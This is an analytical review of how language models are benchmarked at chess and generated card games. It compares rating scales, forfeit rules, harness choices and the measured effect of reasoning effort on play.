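At high effort, OpenAI's models also sometimes failed to reply within the harness's ten-minute limit. In games against the engine, o4-mini timed out in six of 33 at the first level and eight of 30 at the second. Even with 60 minutes allowed, it timed out in four of six games. Neither o3-mini nor o4-mini timed out at low or medium effort. Kolasani and colleagues suspect that certain positions trigger a failure in the model. Twist and colleagues found traces that looped until they hit the output cap, and similar looping could explain the timeouts, but the chess data don't show whether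 it occurred.

The scores depend on how timeouts are counted. LLM Chess excludes them from the games against the random player and states that they count as losses against the engine. But its table of engine results lists only 27 games for o4-mini at high effort against level 1, which is the 33 games played minus the six timeouts. Counting those six as losses lowers the score from 61.1% to 50.0%, slightly below the 53.8% for medium effort. The same change lowers o3-mini's high-effort score only from 67.7% to 63.6%. More reasoning therefore clearly helps o3-mini against this opponent, but o4-mini's gain from medium to high effort disappears when timeouts count as losses.

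More reasoning seems to improve play more than adding proposals from other copies of the model. Kolasani and colleagues had several copies of o4-mini at low effort propose replies, and a copy at medium effort then made the decision. With three proposers, the system did slightly better against the engine than o4-mini at medium effort alone, and with five it did slightly worse.

LLM Chess also reports a correlation of 0.686 between Elo ratings from the engine games and scores on LiveCodeBench, the programming test, and takes this as a sign that chess draws on similar reasoning abilities. The p-value is 0.089, so a correlation at least this strong would appear about 9% of the time by chance if there were no relationship. The ratings cover only eight settings of four models, and two settings of the same model are hardly independent evidence. Such a correlation would appear if more effort improved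 a model's results on both tests, but also if newer models were better at most things.

### Changing the board and the actions

Kolasani and colleagues changed the harness in several ways and tested o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at low effort, against the random player. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Set-up | o4-mini | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3 | 61.7 |
| Board always in the prompt | 83.3 | 66.7 |
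| Legal moves always in the prompt | 93.3 | 68.3 |
| Both in the prompt, moving the only action | 96.7 | 71.7 |
| Board drawn with ordinary letters | 88.3 | 63.3 |
| Board in FEN | 95.0 | 63.3 |
| Board in FEN, no list of legal moves | 86.7 | 36.7 |
| Earlier moves included | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| Model plays White | 83.3 | 78.3 |

With 30 games, a score can have a standard error of up to 9 points, with the maximum when the model wins half its games and loses the other half. The error is smaller when there are many draws or the score is near 0 or 100. Differences of five or ten points in this table may therefore be due to chance.

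The gains for o4-mini are too large to dismiss in this way. The standard harness draws the board with chess symbols. FEN, a notation common in chess software, writes the position on one line, with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. Switching to FEN raised o4-mini's score by 22 points, more than the 13 points it gained from medium effort. A reader who saw only the standard results could blame weak reasoning for errors that came from misreading the board. Grok 3 Mini's score barely changed, so a ranking of the two models also depends on the notation.

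Giving o4-mini the board and legal moves in the prompt, with making a move as its only action, worked about as well as FEN. The researchers conclude that models struggle to manage the three actions. Forfeits can't explain this in o4-mini's case, because it had none in the standard games. Perhaps it sometimes chose a move without asking for the information it needed.

With the board given in FEN, removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score by nearly 27 points and o4-mini's by about 8, though o4-mini's drop could be chance. The paper's main text reports that removing the list hurt Grok 3 Mini but raised o4-mini's score from 73.3% to 86.7%. That comparison also switches the board from the usual drawing to FEN, because the drawing doesn't show whether castling is still allowed. The paper's appendix notes that the right baseline is the score with both FEN and the list, so the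 reported rise is not evidence that o4-mini plays better without the list.

Showing o4-mini the earlier moves cut its blunder rate from 11.2% to 1.6%, yet its score rose by only 3 points. Avoiding blunders is enough to stay ahead of a random player, but winning also takes a different skill, which is forcing checkmate before the move limit without causing a stalemate.

### A rating from games against an engine

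The strongest models beat the random player so often that those games could no longer distinguish between them. LLM Chess therefore also tested models against Komodo's Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable levels. Each level's nominal rating on the chess.com scale is 125 × (level + 1), so level 1 is rated 250 and level 10 is rated 1,375.

In the Elo system, a player with rating R who meets an opponent with rating Rᵢ has an expected score of

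E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rᵢ − R)/400))

A player's expected score is 0.5 against an equally rated opponent and 0.91 against one rated 400 points lower. Kolasani and colleagues looked for the rating R at which a model's expected scores over all its games add up to the points it won. They then added 35 points to R because the models always played Black, which is a slight disadvantage. No finite R fits a model that wins every game or loses every game.

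At low effort, o3 scored 122.5 points in 197 games. These results fit a rating of 723, or 758 after the 35-point correction. The table shows how well that single rating describes the results. The last column gives a separate rating for each level, calculated with the same formula and including the correction.

| Engine level | Engine rating | Expected score | Actual score | Rating from this level alone |
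|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 94% | 81.8% | 546 |
| 2 | 375 | 88% | 72.7% | 580 |
| 3 | 500 | 78% | 75.8% | 733 |
| 4 | 625 | 64% | 68.2% | 792 |
| 5 | 750 | 46% | 71.9% | 948 |
| 10 | 1,375 | 2% | 3.0% | 808 |

A single rating of 758 fits o3's results poorly. Between levels 1 and 5, its expected score falls by 48 percentage points, but its actual score falls by only 10. Games against level 1 alone would give o3 a rating of 546, below the average chess.com user, while games against level 5 alone would give it 948. The standard error formula gives a 95% interval of about 65 rating points either side of 758, which is far too narrow because the formula treats the engine's ratings as exact.

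Grok 3 Mini at high effort shows a similar pattern. Its score of 51.5% against level 1 would predict about 6% against level 5, but it scored 25.0%. Because two unrelated models show this pattern, the engine's lowest levels probably differ in strength by less than their nominal ratings suggest, at least in games against language models. The rating of 758 is still good evidence that o3 was far below a strong human player, because o3 scored only one point in 33 games against level 10. It is much weaker evidence that o3 was better than the average user of the site. The choice of opponents is one of several reasons why chess ratings of language models disagree.

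### Newer models on the leaderboard

Saplin writes in *LLM Chess*, the project's own description, that reasoning models saturated the test against the random player in 2025. The leaderboard now combines games against the random player and the engine in one Elo rating. Forfeits count as losses, so a low rating can still mean either that a model plays weak chess or that it fails to follow the game's protocol.

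Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* in April that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had taken first place with a rating of 1,511, ahead of GPT-5 at medium effort with 1,087. Both are well above o3's 758, although the rating method has changed slightly. The weak play of early 2025 was therefore not a fixed limit of language models.

The two leading models are 424 points apart, but they come from different developers, so the gap can't be used to measure how much the reasoning trace contributes to either model's score. The winner's reasoning can't be turned off, so it can't be compared with the same weights running without reasoning. The closest substitute is to run such a model at several effort levels against the same opponents and count timeouts and forfeits separately.

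## Why chess ratings of language models disagree

Kolasani and colleagues gave o3 a rating of 758, based on its games against an engine. Three other chess tests give the same model 1,009, 1,334 and 1,948. Each test has its own scale, and the tests also differ in their opponents, board formats and treatment of illegal moves. On a single scale, the highest-rated o3 would score 99.9% against the lowest-rated one.

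### Game Arena

Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena with Google DeepMind in August 2025. In its chess matches, as described in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), models play each other through text alone, without tools. On each turn, a model receives the position in FEN and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it replies with an illegal move, the harness reports only that the move is invalid. The model gets three retries and loses the game if they all fail. Each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour, although Google had promised over a hundred in its launch announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*.

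The launch included a three-day knockout exhibition between eight models. o3 won and xAI's Grok 4 came second. Each match was a best of four games, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Kaggle to host AI chess tournament* (2025), so the result is weak evidence about which model was stronger. The organisers based their ranking on a much larger set of games played off-stream. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* lists estimated human ratings of 1,686 for o3 and 1,395 for Grok 4.

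By February 2026, two Google models led the table, Gemini 3 Pro (1,325) and Gemini 3 Flash (1,297), followed by o3 (1,009), GPT-5.2 (933), Grok 4 (773), Grok 4.1 Fast (632) and GPT-5 mini (525). Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus (236), Sonnet (189) and Haiku (122) were rated lower. The scale sets the weakest model, apparently DeepSeek V3.2, at zero.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest standings, from November 2026, covering 39 models and 8,838 games. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,648, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash (1,459) and GPT-6 Astra (1,437). Each pair of models now plays at most 40 games, and about 12 on average, because the scheduler assigns fewer games once confidence about which model is stronger exceeds 95%. Playing fewer games probably reduces accuracy only slightly. When the researchers replayed an earlier tournament of 6,120 chess games, the scheduler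 produced almost the same ranking using only 1,462 of them.

Google helps run this test, and its own models lead it. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, which announced the February results, Google DeepMind product manager Kelly (2026) still calls the platform independent. There are good reasons to believe the lead is genuine. The harness is public, wins and losses leave little room for judgment, and Gemini models have also topped chess rankings that Google does not run, including the LLM Chess leaderboard in April 2026. Kelly also points to the models' visible thoughts about pawn structure and king safety as signs of strategic reasoning. The ratings can't test that claim, because the table doesn't compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

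### ChessArena's four modes

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. Its 13 models played more than 800 games in four modes named after forms of human chess. The models mostly played each other, but the pool also included a random player and Maia-1100, a neural network that imitates amateur players and that no model beat.

Bullet is the only mode that forbids written reasoning, so the model must reply with just a move. In Blitz, the model gets the same board but may reason first. Standard uses the same prompt as Blitz but is for reasoning models, which also get a larger output cap (16,384 tokens instead of 4,096). Differences between Blitz and Standard results therefore mainly reflect differences between the models. Blindfold allows reasoning but replaces the board with the moves so far, presented as a conversation, so it tests whether the model can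 keep track of the position.

Comparing Bullet with Blitz isolates the effect of written working only in models without a long reasoning trace. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results when the prompt listed the legal moves. The last two columns come from a separate test on 1,000 positions and give the percentage of replies that were among the three best moves according to the chess engine Stockfish.

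| Model | Rating, Blitz | Rating, Bullet | Top-three moves, Blitz | Top-three moves, Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,686 | 1,583 | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,553 | 1,382 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1,483 | 1,369 | 24.9 | 17.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,654 | | 26.1 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | | | 26.7 | 16.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that forbidding written reasoning severely impairs play. All three models with both ratings did do worse in Bullet, by 103 to 171 points, but each model's two 95% intervals overlap, and DeepSeek-V3 played only 22 Bullet games. On the 1,000 positions, which were the same in both modes, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 chose equally good moves with and without written working. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 clearly did worse without it. The benefit of a short written analysis therefore seems to depend on the model.

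Listing the legal moves can affect a model's chess rating as much as allowing it to reason. In Standard mode, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating was 1,819 with the list and 1,616 without it.

### What a rating without an anchor leaves open

The Elo formula predicts a score from the difference between two ratings, so adding the same number to every rating doesn't change the predictions. Suppose model A scores 75% against B, and B scores 75% against C. Each result corresponds to a gap of 191 points. The table shows three ways to turn those gaps into ratings.

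| Model | Weakest model set to 0 | Average set to 1,500 | C scores 50% against an engine rated 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 382 | 1,691 | 1,282 |
| B | 191 | 1,500 | 1,091 |
| C | 0 | 1,309 | 900 |

All three columns predict the same results between A, B and C. Only the last column rates the models against a player outside the group, the engine, so its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the engine's own rating. In the first column, adding a newcomer that scores 25% against C would set the newcomer's rating to zero and raise A's to 573, even though A's play had not changed.

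Game Arena's tables work like the first column. The 323-point difference between Gemini 3 Pro's 1,325 in February and Gemini 4 Carbon's 1,648 in November doesn't measure progress, because the November pool has no DeepSeek models, so a different model probably defines zero. Differences within one table are more informative. o3's rating dropped from 1,686 in the August 2025 estimates to 1,009 in February, while its lead over Grok 4 changed much less, from 291 points to 236.

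Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also roughly calibrate models to an external scale. They play the models against several levels of Stockfish and convert the results using ratings from CCRL, a list based on games between chess engines. They warn that this is less reliable for models weaker or stronger than all of those levels. If the August estimates came from a similar method, "human rating" describes them only loosely.

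ChessArena has no fixed anchor either. Every player, including Maia-1100 and the random player, starts at 1,500, and its rating then rises or falls with its results. The random player finished at 1,524, which means only that it did about as well as its starting rating predicted. A person with that rating on a human chess site would probably be an ordinary amateur.

### One model on four scales

ChessBenchLLM's public ladder, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, does use fixed anchors. These are Maia programs, which earned their ratings over thousands of games on the chess site Lichess. The ladder holds those ratings constant and updates only the language models' ratings. The table compares the four tests.

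| | LLM Chess | Game Arena | ChessArena | ChessBenchLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | random player, engine | other models | other models, Maia-1100, random player | engines, other models |
| Board | drawn with chess symbols | FEN | FEN, except in Blindfold | FEN and a drawing |
| Earlier moves | none | all | last ten; all in Blindfold | all |
| Legal moves listed | on request | no | for most models | no |
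| Retries after an illegal move | two | three | five | one |
| Scale set by | engine's nominal ratings | weakest model at 0 | starting value of 1,500 | fixed ratings of engines |
| o3's rating | 758 (low effort) | 1,009 (February 2026) | 1,948 | 1,334 |

If only the zero point differed, subtracting a constant would reconcile two of these scales. ChessArena and ChessBenchLLM share several players, so it is possible to try this. Subtracting 592 points from every ChessArena rating makes the two agree on Maia-1100. (Both language models in the table played without a list of legal moves.)

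| Player | ChessArena | ChessArena minus 592 | ChessBenchLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | 2,220 | 1,628 | 1,628 |
| o3 | 1,948 | 1,356 | 1,334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,616 | 1,024 | 345 |
| Random player | 1,524 | 932 | 400 |

The shift works for o3, but the close match is partly luck, because o3's ChessBenchLLM rating is uncertain by about 250 points either way. The shift fails badly for the random player and Gemini 2.5 Pro. ChessBenchLLM set the random player's rating at 400 by convention, because that is the lowest rating Lichess allows. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating, however, comes from 48 games, and the model ranks below the random player on one ladder and above it on the other.

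Forfeits for illegal moves probably explain much of the disagreement. Suppose 10% of a model's attempted moves are illegal, independently of each other. With one retry per move, it would forfeit 33% of games in which it has to make 40 moves. With three retries it would forfeit 0.4%, and with five almost none. On ChessBenchLLM, which allows one retry, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first attempt was illegal on about 7% of its moves. Real models tend to repeat a mistake in the same position, so extra retries help less than this calculation suggests. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses even with Game Arena's three retries.

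Forfeits also compress the rating scale. A model that forfeits one game in ten against any opponent can score at most 90%, so even if it won every other game against a random player, it would be rated only 382 points higher.

The problem extends beyond these four tests. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reviews research on chess language models and finds that no two papers use the same tournament setting. It concludes that the papers' ratings can't be fairly compared with each other or with ratings on Lichess and Chess.com.

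Results also depend on when the test was run. ChessArena found that no model could beat Maia-1100, but it tested only models from 2025 and earlier. By mid-November 2026, ChessBenchLLM rated many newer models above Maia-1100. Most of these had played few games, but GPT-6 Astra at high effort had played 61, and the 95% interval for its rating, 1,895 to 2,096, is well above Maia-1100's 1,628.

### Good chess without written reasoning

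One of the models above Maia-1100 on that ladder, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from September 2023, writes no reasoning. It is a completion model, which continues a text instead of answering in a chat. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave it the start of a game record in PGN, the usual text format for chess games, and had it write the next move. After "1. e4", it wrote "e5", a standard reply. Over a few dozen games and thousands of moves, it never made an illegal move, and it beat Carlini, a casual player.

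The model was continuing a document, and it did not always choose the best move. When Carlini began a record with a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model copied the blunder. When he kept the positions in a set of puzzles but replaced the moves leading to them with legal, absurd ones, the model did only about half as well as with the real game records. It may have been imitating weak players, or it may have lost track of the board. Either way, a test that shows only the current position would miss much of this model's skill.

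In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight published *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, which tested 13 models against Stockfish on its lowest setting. Most, including newer models, played terribly, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the exception. Dynomight suggested four explanations. Chat training might destroy an ability that large base models have, this model might have seen more chess games, its architecture might differ, or different kinds of training data might compete. A follow-up post attributed the difference mainly to the chat format. According to Willison's (2024) summary of that post, *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, presenting the game as a conversation makes the moves much worse, but GPT-4o played nearly as well as the older model after a lot of work on the prompt. Some of the chat models' weakness therefore came from how testers asked for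 a move.

When the prompt did not list the legal moves, all five non-reasoning models in ChessArena made legal moves more often from the game record (Blindfold mode) than from the board in FEN. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 64.5% to 78.5%. The reasoning models made legal moves less often from the game record, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 82.5% to 44.6% as it tried to rebuild the board in its reasoning. The non-reasoning models' moves were not consistently better, so their play was still far from the 2023 model's level.

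Estimates of that level vary. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites about 1,750, and ChessBenchLLM gives 1,643. ChessBenchLLM rates a GPT-3.5 chat model from June 2023 at −250, nearly 1,900 points lower. Neither model was trained to write a reasoning trace, so reasoning can't account for the gap. With specialised training on chess, the Llama model trained for *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* reached an estimated 2,630 against Stockfish.

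A language model can learn to play strong chess from game records and choose each move without writing any analysis. If one model beats another at chess, the cause may be its training data or its reasoning, and a rating alone doesn't show which.

### Reasoning on and off on one ladder

ChessBenchLLM rates several models with and without thinking against the same anchors. GPT-5.1 has a rating of 1,430 at high effort and 487 with thinking off. GPT-5.2's ratings are 1,072 and 645. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance, and their size doesn't depend on the scale's zero point. Part of each gap may come from forfeits for illegal moves, since GPT-5.1's first attempt was legal on 99.7% of moves with thinking and 96.1% without.

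More reasoning effort doesn't always raise a model's chess rating. GPT-5.5 is rated 103 without thinking and 523 at low effort, but 501 at its highest setting, which costs about eight times as much per game.

These gaps also matter for Game Arena's ratings, because it ran every model at its provider's default settings. Anthropic's default for the Claude 4.5 models is no extended thinking. If Game Arena kept that default, they may rank near the bottom of the February table more because of the setting than because of the models themselves. On ChessBenchLLM, Claude Opus 4.5 is rated 175 without thinking and 1,010 at high effort, though the second rating is based on only 17 games.

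## Newly generated games played with smaller and larger thinking budgets

A model may play chess well because it has read many game records, so its chess rating is an uncertain measure of its reasoning. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had models play newly generated card games instead. They also ran four of the models at low and high effort on the same deals. All four won more chips at high effort, but the gain was statistically significant for only one.

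*Measuring General Intelligence* (2025) tested models on games that a language model had invented and coded. The models played against agents trained on each game. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7 to 9% of their games, while the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won 31 to 36%. Although the games were new, this is another comparison across model families, so it does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

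### How the generator makes a game

Every GENSTRAT game is a betting game for two players, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and each holds cards the other can't see. Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, two tiny versions of poker that game theorists use as test cases, belong to the same family. The generator uses a random seed to create a series of phases, such as betting, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to look at hidden cards. It also sets the conditions that determine which phase comes next and selects the deck, hand sizes and scoring rule. Each component has its own rule text, so the program can assemble a full rulebook.

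The program then simulates random play and rejects games that work badly, such as those where one seat wins more than 65% of decided deals. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. The researchers picked 50 of these by repeatedly adding the game least like the ones they already had.

They describe each game by five properties, measured with simple programmed players and no language model results. The last column gives the rank of game 4643 among the 50 games.

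| Property | What the simulations measure | Percentile of game 4643 |
|---|---|---|
| State space | how many distinct situations players meet in 3,000 random deals (logarithmic scale) | 82nd |
| Temporal contingency | how far the comparison between actions depends on later play and unseen cards | 88th |
| Opponent dependence | how far that comparison depends on who the opponent is | 44th |
| Information | how many chips a player gains by planning around its own cards | 46th |
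| Precision | how much a player loses by choosing a near neighbour of the best action | 48th |

Temporal contingency, the least obvious of these, is the share of the variance in payoffs that comes from the interaction between the player's action and how the game unfolds. Suppose betting wins 4 chips if the deal unfolds one way and loses 4 if it unfolds the other, while checking (not betting) neither wins nor loses chips. Neither action is better on average. Half of the variance comes from one future being better than the other overall, and half comes from the interaction, because the better action depends on the future. The score is therefore 0.5.

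### One generated game

Game 4643 uses eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player starts with ten chips, puts three in the pot and receives three cards. Players with certain hands get a secret position and see one of their opponent's cards.

Up to two rounds of betting follow. Players can bet any number of chips in the first round and one chip at a time in the second. Between the rounds, each player may look at an opposing card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. Both then draw a card, and the player with more chips gets another look. After the betting, if either player has a pair, both secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff. If the first player has a king, a card swap becomes available.

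At the end, a hand scores the sum of its ranks (11 for a jack, 12 for a queen, 13 for a king), plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king. A pair of jacks therefore beats a pair of queens by 25 to 24, and a king is worth 10, the same as a ten, so a model that relies on poker rankings will overvalue its kings.

The private information also changes as the deal goes on. At the first bet, a player who has seen only its own three cards faces ten possible opposing hands. Seeing one of the opponent's cards cuts this to six. Once both players have drawn, the deck is empty, and each can work out the other's hand by elimination. The paid look between the rounds therefore seems worthless, since the player will know the card before the next bet anyway, but a model has to think one phase ahead to notice this.

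### Strength in chips per game

Each match is a single deal. The model receives the rulebook, the game information it is allowed to have seen so far, and a list of legal actions. It isn't told who its opponent is and has no memory of earlier deals. If the harness can't read a reply, it substitutes a default action. Default actions produced the ranking in the game-theory tests that Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to correct, but here they made up at most 0.33% of any model's moves, too few to have produced the ranking.

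The researchers measure a match by its margin, the chips one player gains minus the chips the other gains, so winning 3 chips is a margin of 6. They then fit strengths α to all the matches, so that

margin of i against j = αᵢ − αⱼ + error

with the strengths of all models adding up to zero. In 40,412 matches between twelve models, GPT-6 Astra came out at +0.72, Gemini 3.1 Pro at +0.63 and Llama 3.3 70B, in last place, at −2.56. The formula predicts a margin of 3.28 between the first and last of these, which means that GPT-6 Astra should take about 1.6 chips from Llama per deal.

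A player can win most deals and still have a negative margin. For example, a player who wins one chip on each of seven deals and loses four on each of three others wins 70% of the time but ends up five chips behind. The margin is the fairer measure because the prompt told models to maximise their expected chips. When Shadarevian and colleagues ranked the models by wins instead, the order changed noticeably, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings.

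Like the chess ratings on Game Arena, these strengths depend on which models take part. But the researchers also solved 27 of the 50 games, nearly all of them exactly, which gives them a fixed reference point. In these games, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy in both seats can't lose on average. The leading models broke even against it, while the three weakest lost almost a chip per deal. In the 24 solved games where the researchers scored individual decisions, GPT-6 Astra chose an optimal action 99% of the time, so more thinking could hardly improve its results there.

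### The same deal at two effort levels

For the experiment on thinking, the researchers ran GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro at low and high effort. In each of 260 pairs of games, the low-effort and high-effort versions of one model played the same deal against the same opponent.

The pairing matters because the cards usually affect the margin far more than a little extra thinking does. The table shows invented margins for four deals.

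| Deal | Low effort | High effort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +10 | +2 |
| 2 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −4 | +2 |
| 4 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Average | −1 | 0 | +1 |

If the low-effort variant had played only deals 1 and 2 and the high-effort variant only deals 3 and 4, their averages would have been +6 and −7, and more thinking would have appeared to make play worse. With four unmatched deals for each variant, the standard error of the one-chip gain would be about 6 chips. Matching the deals reduces it to about 0.6, because the effects of good and bad cards cancel within each row.

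In the real matches, models in every family won more chips at high effort. The average gain ranged from 0.06 chips per game for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro was significant. That gain is large for this tournament, since it slightly exceeds the 0.47 gap between the two Gemini models in the main ranking.

The other three results are too imprecise to rule out a benefit from extra effort. If the researchers divided the 260 pairs evenly, each family had only about 65. In an earlier set of matches against a programmed opponent, averages over 50 repeated deals had standard errors from 0.07 chips in one simple game to about 1 chip in another game. A real gain of a quarter of a chip could easily go undetected. All four gains are positive, but this is only weak evidence of a general benefit, because it would happen one time in 16 if effort made no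 difference.

Shadarevian and colleagues do not break the effect down by kind of game. Both variants may already play the simple games almost perfectly, in which case an average that includes many of those games would understate the gain on the hard ones.

### What else could differ within a pair

The researchers attribute any difference within a pair to the thinking budget. This is reasonable on average, since both variants had the same rules, cards and opponent, but a single pair can also differ by chance. When given an identical prompt again, models repeated their answer only 88 to 97% of the time, so two runs at the same effort would sometimes end differently. An opponent that is itself a language model might also vary its replies. This variation makes the estimate noisier but doesn't favour either variant. The researchers stored all request settings with the data, so others can check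 whether anything besides effort changed, such as the output cap.

Comparing model families is harder because effort levels don't match across providers. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have gained the most because its two settings differ most in reasoning length, not because it uses each token better. Both variants of each model reason, so the experiment measures the benefit of more reasoning over less, rather than over none.

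### Scoring the reasoning in the traces

To find out what kind of reasoning is associated with good play, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash rate how much the trace behind each of 9,778 moves dealt with the opponent's likely behaviour, private information, and planning ahead.

Models did not adapt their reasoning much to the game. They did not write more about private information in games where it mattered most, or about future phases in games with high temporal contingency. Only reasoning about the opponent increased with the corresponding property of the game, and that relationship was weak.

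Traces that did suit the game were associated with better results for two of the three kinds of reasoning. In the third of games where private information mattered most, each extra point for reasoning about it was associated with an increase in margin 1.15 chips larger than in other games. For planning ahead, the difference was 0.93 chips in the third of games with the highest temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent showed no such benefit, even in games where the best action depends heavily on the opponent.

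These are associations, because nobody assigned the models a style of reasoning. A strong hand may give a model more to write about and also win more chips, so even within one model, the best-scored traces could accompany the biggest wins without causing them. To test for a causal effect, researchers could have the same model play a deal several times and prompt it to plan ahead in only some of those runs.

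The researchers also compared four judges. This check matters because the main judge is a Google model, several of the players are Google models, and one of the paper's four authors works at Google. If different judges give similar scores, the result is less likely to come from one model's bias. But all the judges were given the same text, so their agreement can't show that the text is a complete record of how the playing model chose its move. Their agreement also can't remove the influence of the cards.

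### More thinking or more knowledge of the opponent

Reasoning about the opponent may bring little benefit because a single deal gives little evidence of how the opponent plays. In another experiment, the tested models played with and without a description of the opponent's strategy in the prompt. The opponents were programs, written by three language models, that implemented complete strategies for 20 of the games.

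Knowing the strategy was worth 0.72 chips per game on average, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.30. For five games, the researchers also calculated the best and worst possible responses to each program. The last two columns show where each model fell on a scale from the worst response (0) to the best (1).

| Model | Gain from knowing the strategy | 95% interval | Strategy hidden | Strategy known |
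|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.87 | 0.27 to 1.53 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.90 | −0.23 to 2.08 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.45 | −0.55 to 1.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 come from sampling error. Once GPT-5.4 and Claude knew the strategy, they exploited it about as well as possible, so they had previously lacked the information rather than the ability to use it. On these five games, Llama did no better with the description than without it.

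The gain of 0.72 chips from knowing the opponent's strategy is larger than any family's gain from higher effort, but its interval includes Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.53. The experiments also used different sets of models, and the one comparing known and hidden strategies did not include Gemini 3.1 Pro. A direct comparison would run one model at both effort levels against the same program, first with the program's strategy hidden and then with it known. That would also show whether more thinking can partly make up for not knowing the strategy or helps only when the model knows it.

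### Where a model gains

In addition to a ranking by wins, GENSTRAT gives each model a profile, which estimates how its strength changes as one property of the games increases and the other four stay fixed. For example, Gemma 4 31B gains 0.19 chips per game relative to the average model for each standard deviation increase in the information property. Eleven of the 60 estimates are significant, and six of those concern temporal contingency. The gap between the best and worst models is 1.8 chips per game in the third of games with the lowest temporal contingency and 5.0 in the third with the highest.

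The profiles are less settled than the ranking. In May 2026, Shadarevian and colleagues published a first version with nine models and six properties, defined differently. In that version, the strength of the three leading models hardly changed with a game's temporal depth, an earlier form of temporal contingency. They also described GPT-5 and Claude as noticeably more erratic across similar games than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but under the revised method all the leading models from the spring tournament score similarly on this. A profile evidently depends on how the researchers define the properties, so it is a weak basis for choosing between two closely ranked models.

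### How far the results carry

The researchers tested whether the ranking holds in other games. On ten new games from the same generator, the models' strengths had a rank correlation of 0.96 with predictions fixed before play. On ten card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83. The researchers also built six quite different games, including a board game with hidden pieces, a repeated market and a contract negotiation. The correlations for these games ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 individually, and the correlation for all six together was 0.95. The correlation with LMArena, a general leaderboard based on users' votes, was 0.75.

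Some of this agreement comes simply from the gap between stronger and weaker models. In the board game and the market, the five leading models all finished above average and the other five all finished below. If the order within each group were random, the expected correlation would still be 0.76, close to the 0.79 and 0.78 observed in the two games. These results confirm that the leading models are stronger but add little about the order among them. The combined result of 0.95 is better evidence of a shared skill. A model's rank can still change a lot between games. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game but sixth to eighth in the three new card games.

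All these tests concern the ranking of models, not the gain from thinking longer. Extra effort might help much more in negotiations with many rounds, where a model can learn about its opponent, or it might not help at all. Finding out would require repeating the same comparisons of low and high effort in those games.

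## Unfamiliar and disguised games: reasoning or recall

A language model can play a familiar game well by remembering it, as models that learned chess from game records do. Researchers can prevent this by generating new games, or by hiding or disguising the rules of an existing game and measuring how much worse the model plays. Experiments with hidden and disguised rules show that familiar names help models, but the strongest models can often manage without them. These experiments show less about what a long reasoning trace adds, because most of them either don't test models without a long trace or change something else at the same time.

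### Learning the rules by playing

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on simple video games with hidden rules. At each step, the model receives a list of objects, identified only by colour and position on a grid, and chooses an action. In a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, the player must take a key to a door, but the model sees these only as an orange object and a green one. It isn't told which object it controls. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote over 12,000 characters about this problem before its first move. It then moved up, saw that the dark blue object had moved, and concluded that this was the player.

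Each game has nine levels, and later levels add new rules. A model must win a level twice in a row to reach the next. Every model played in two conditions. In the first, the model reasons before each move, and the harness copies that reasoning into the record, where the model can read it on later turns. In the second, the record contains only observations and actions.

| Model | Levels solved, reasoning copied | Levels solved, actions only |
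|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 55% | 19% |
| Range for all eight models | 11–65% | 13–31% |

With their reasoning copied, several models solved over 80% of the levels in the Zelda game and in Bait, a puzzle about pushing boxes into holes. With actions only, no model solved more than half of the levels in any game. Botos and colleagues call this a uniform collapse, but the smallest model, Qwen3.5 9B, is an exception. It solved 11% of levels with reasoning, and every model solved at least 13% without it, so removing reasoning did not lower its score.

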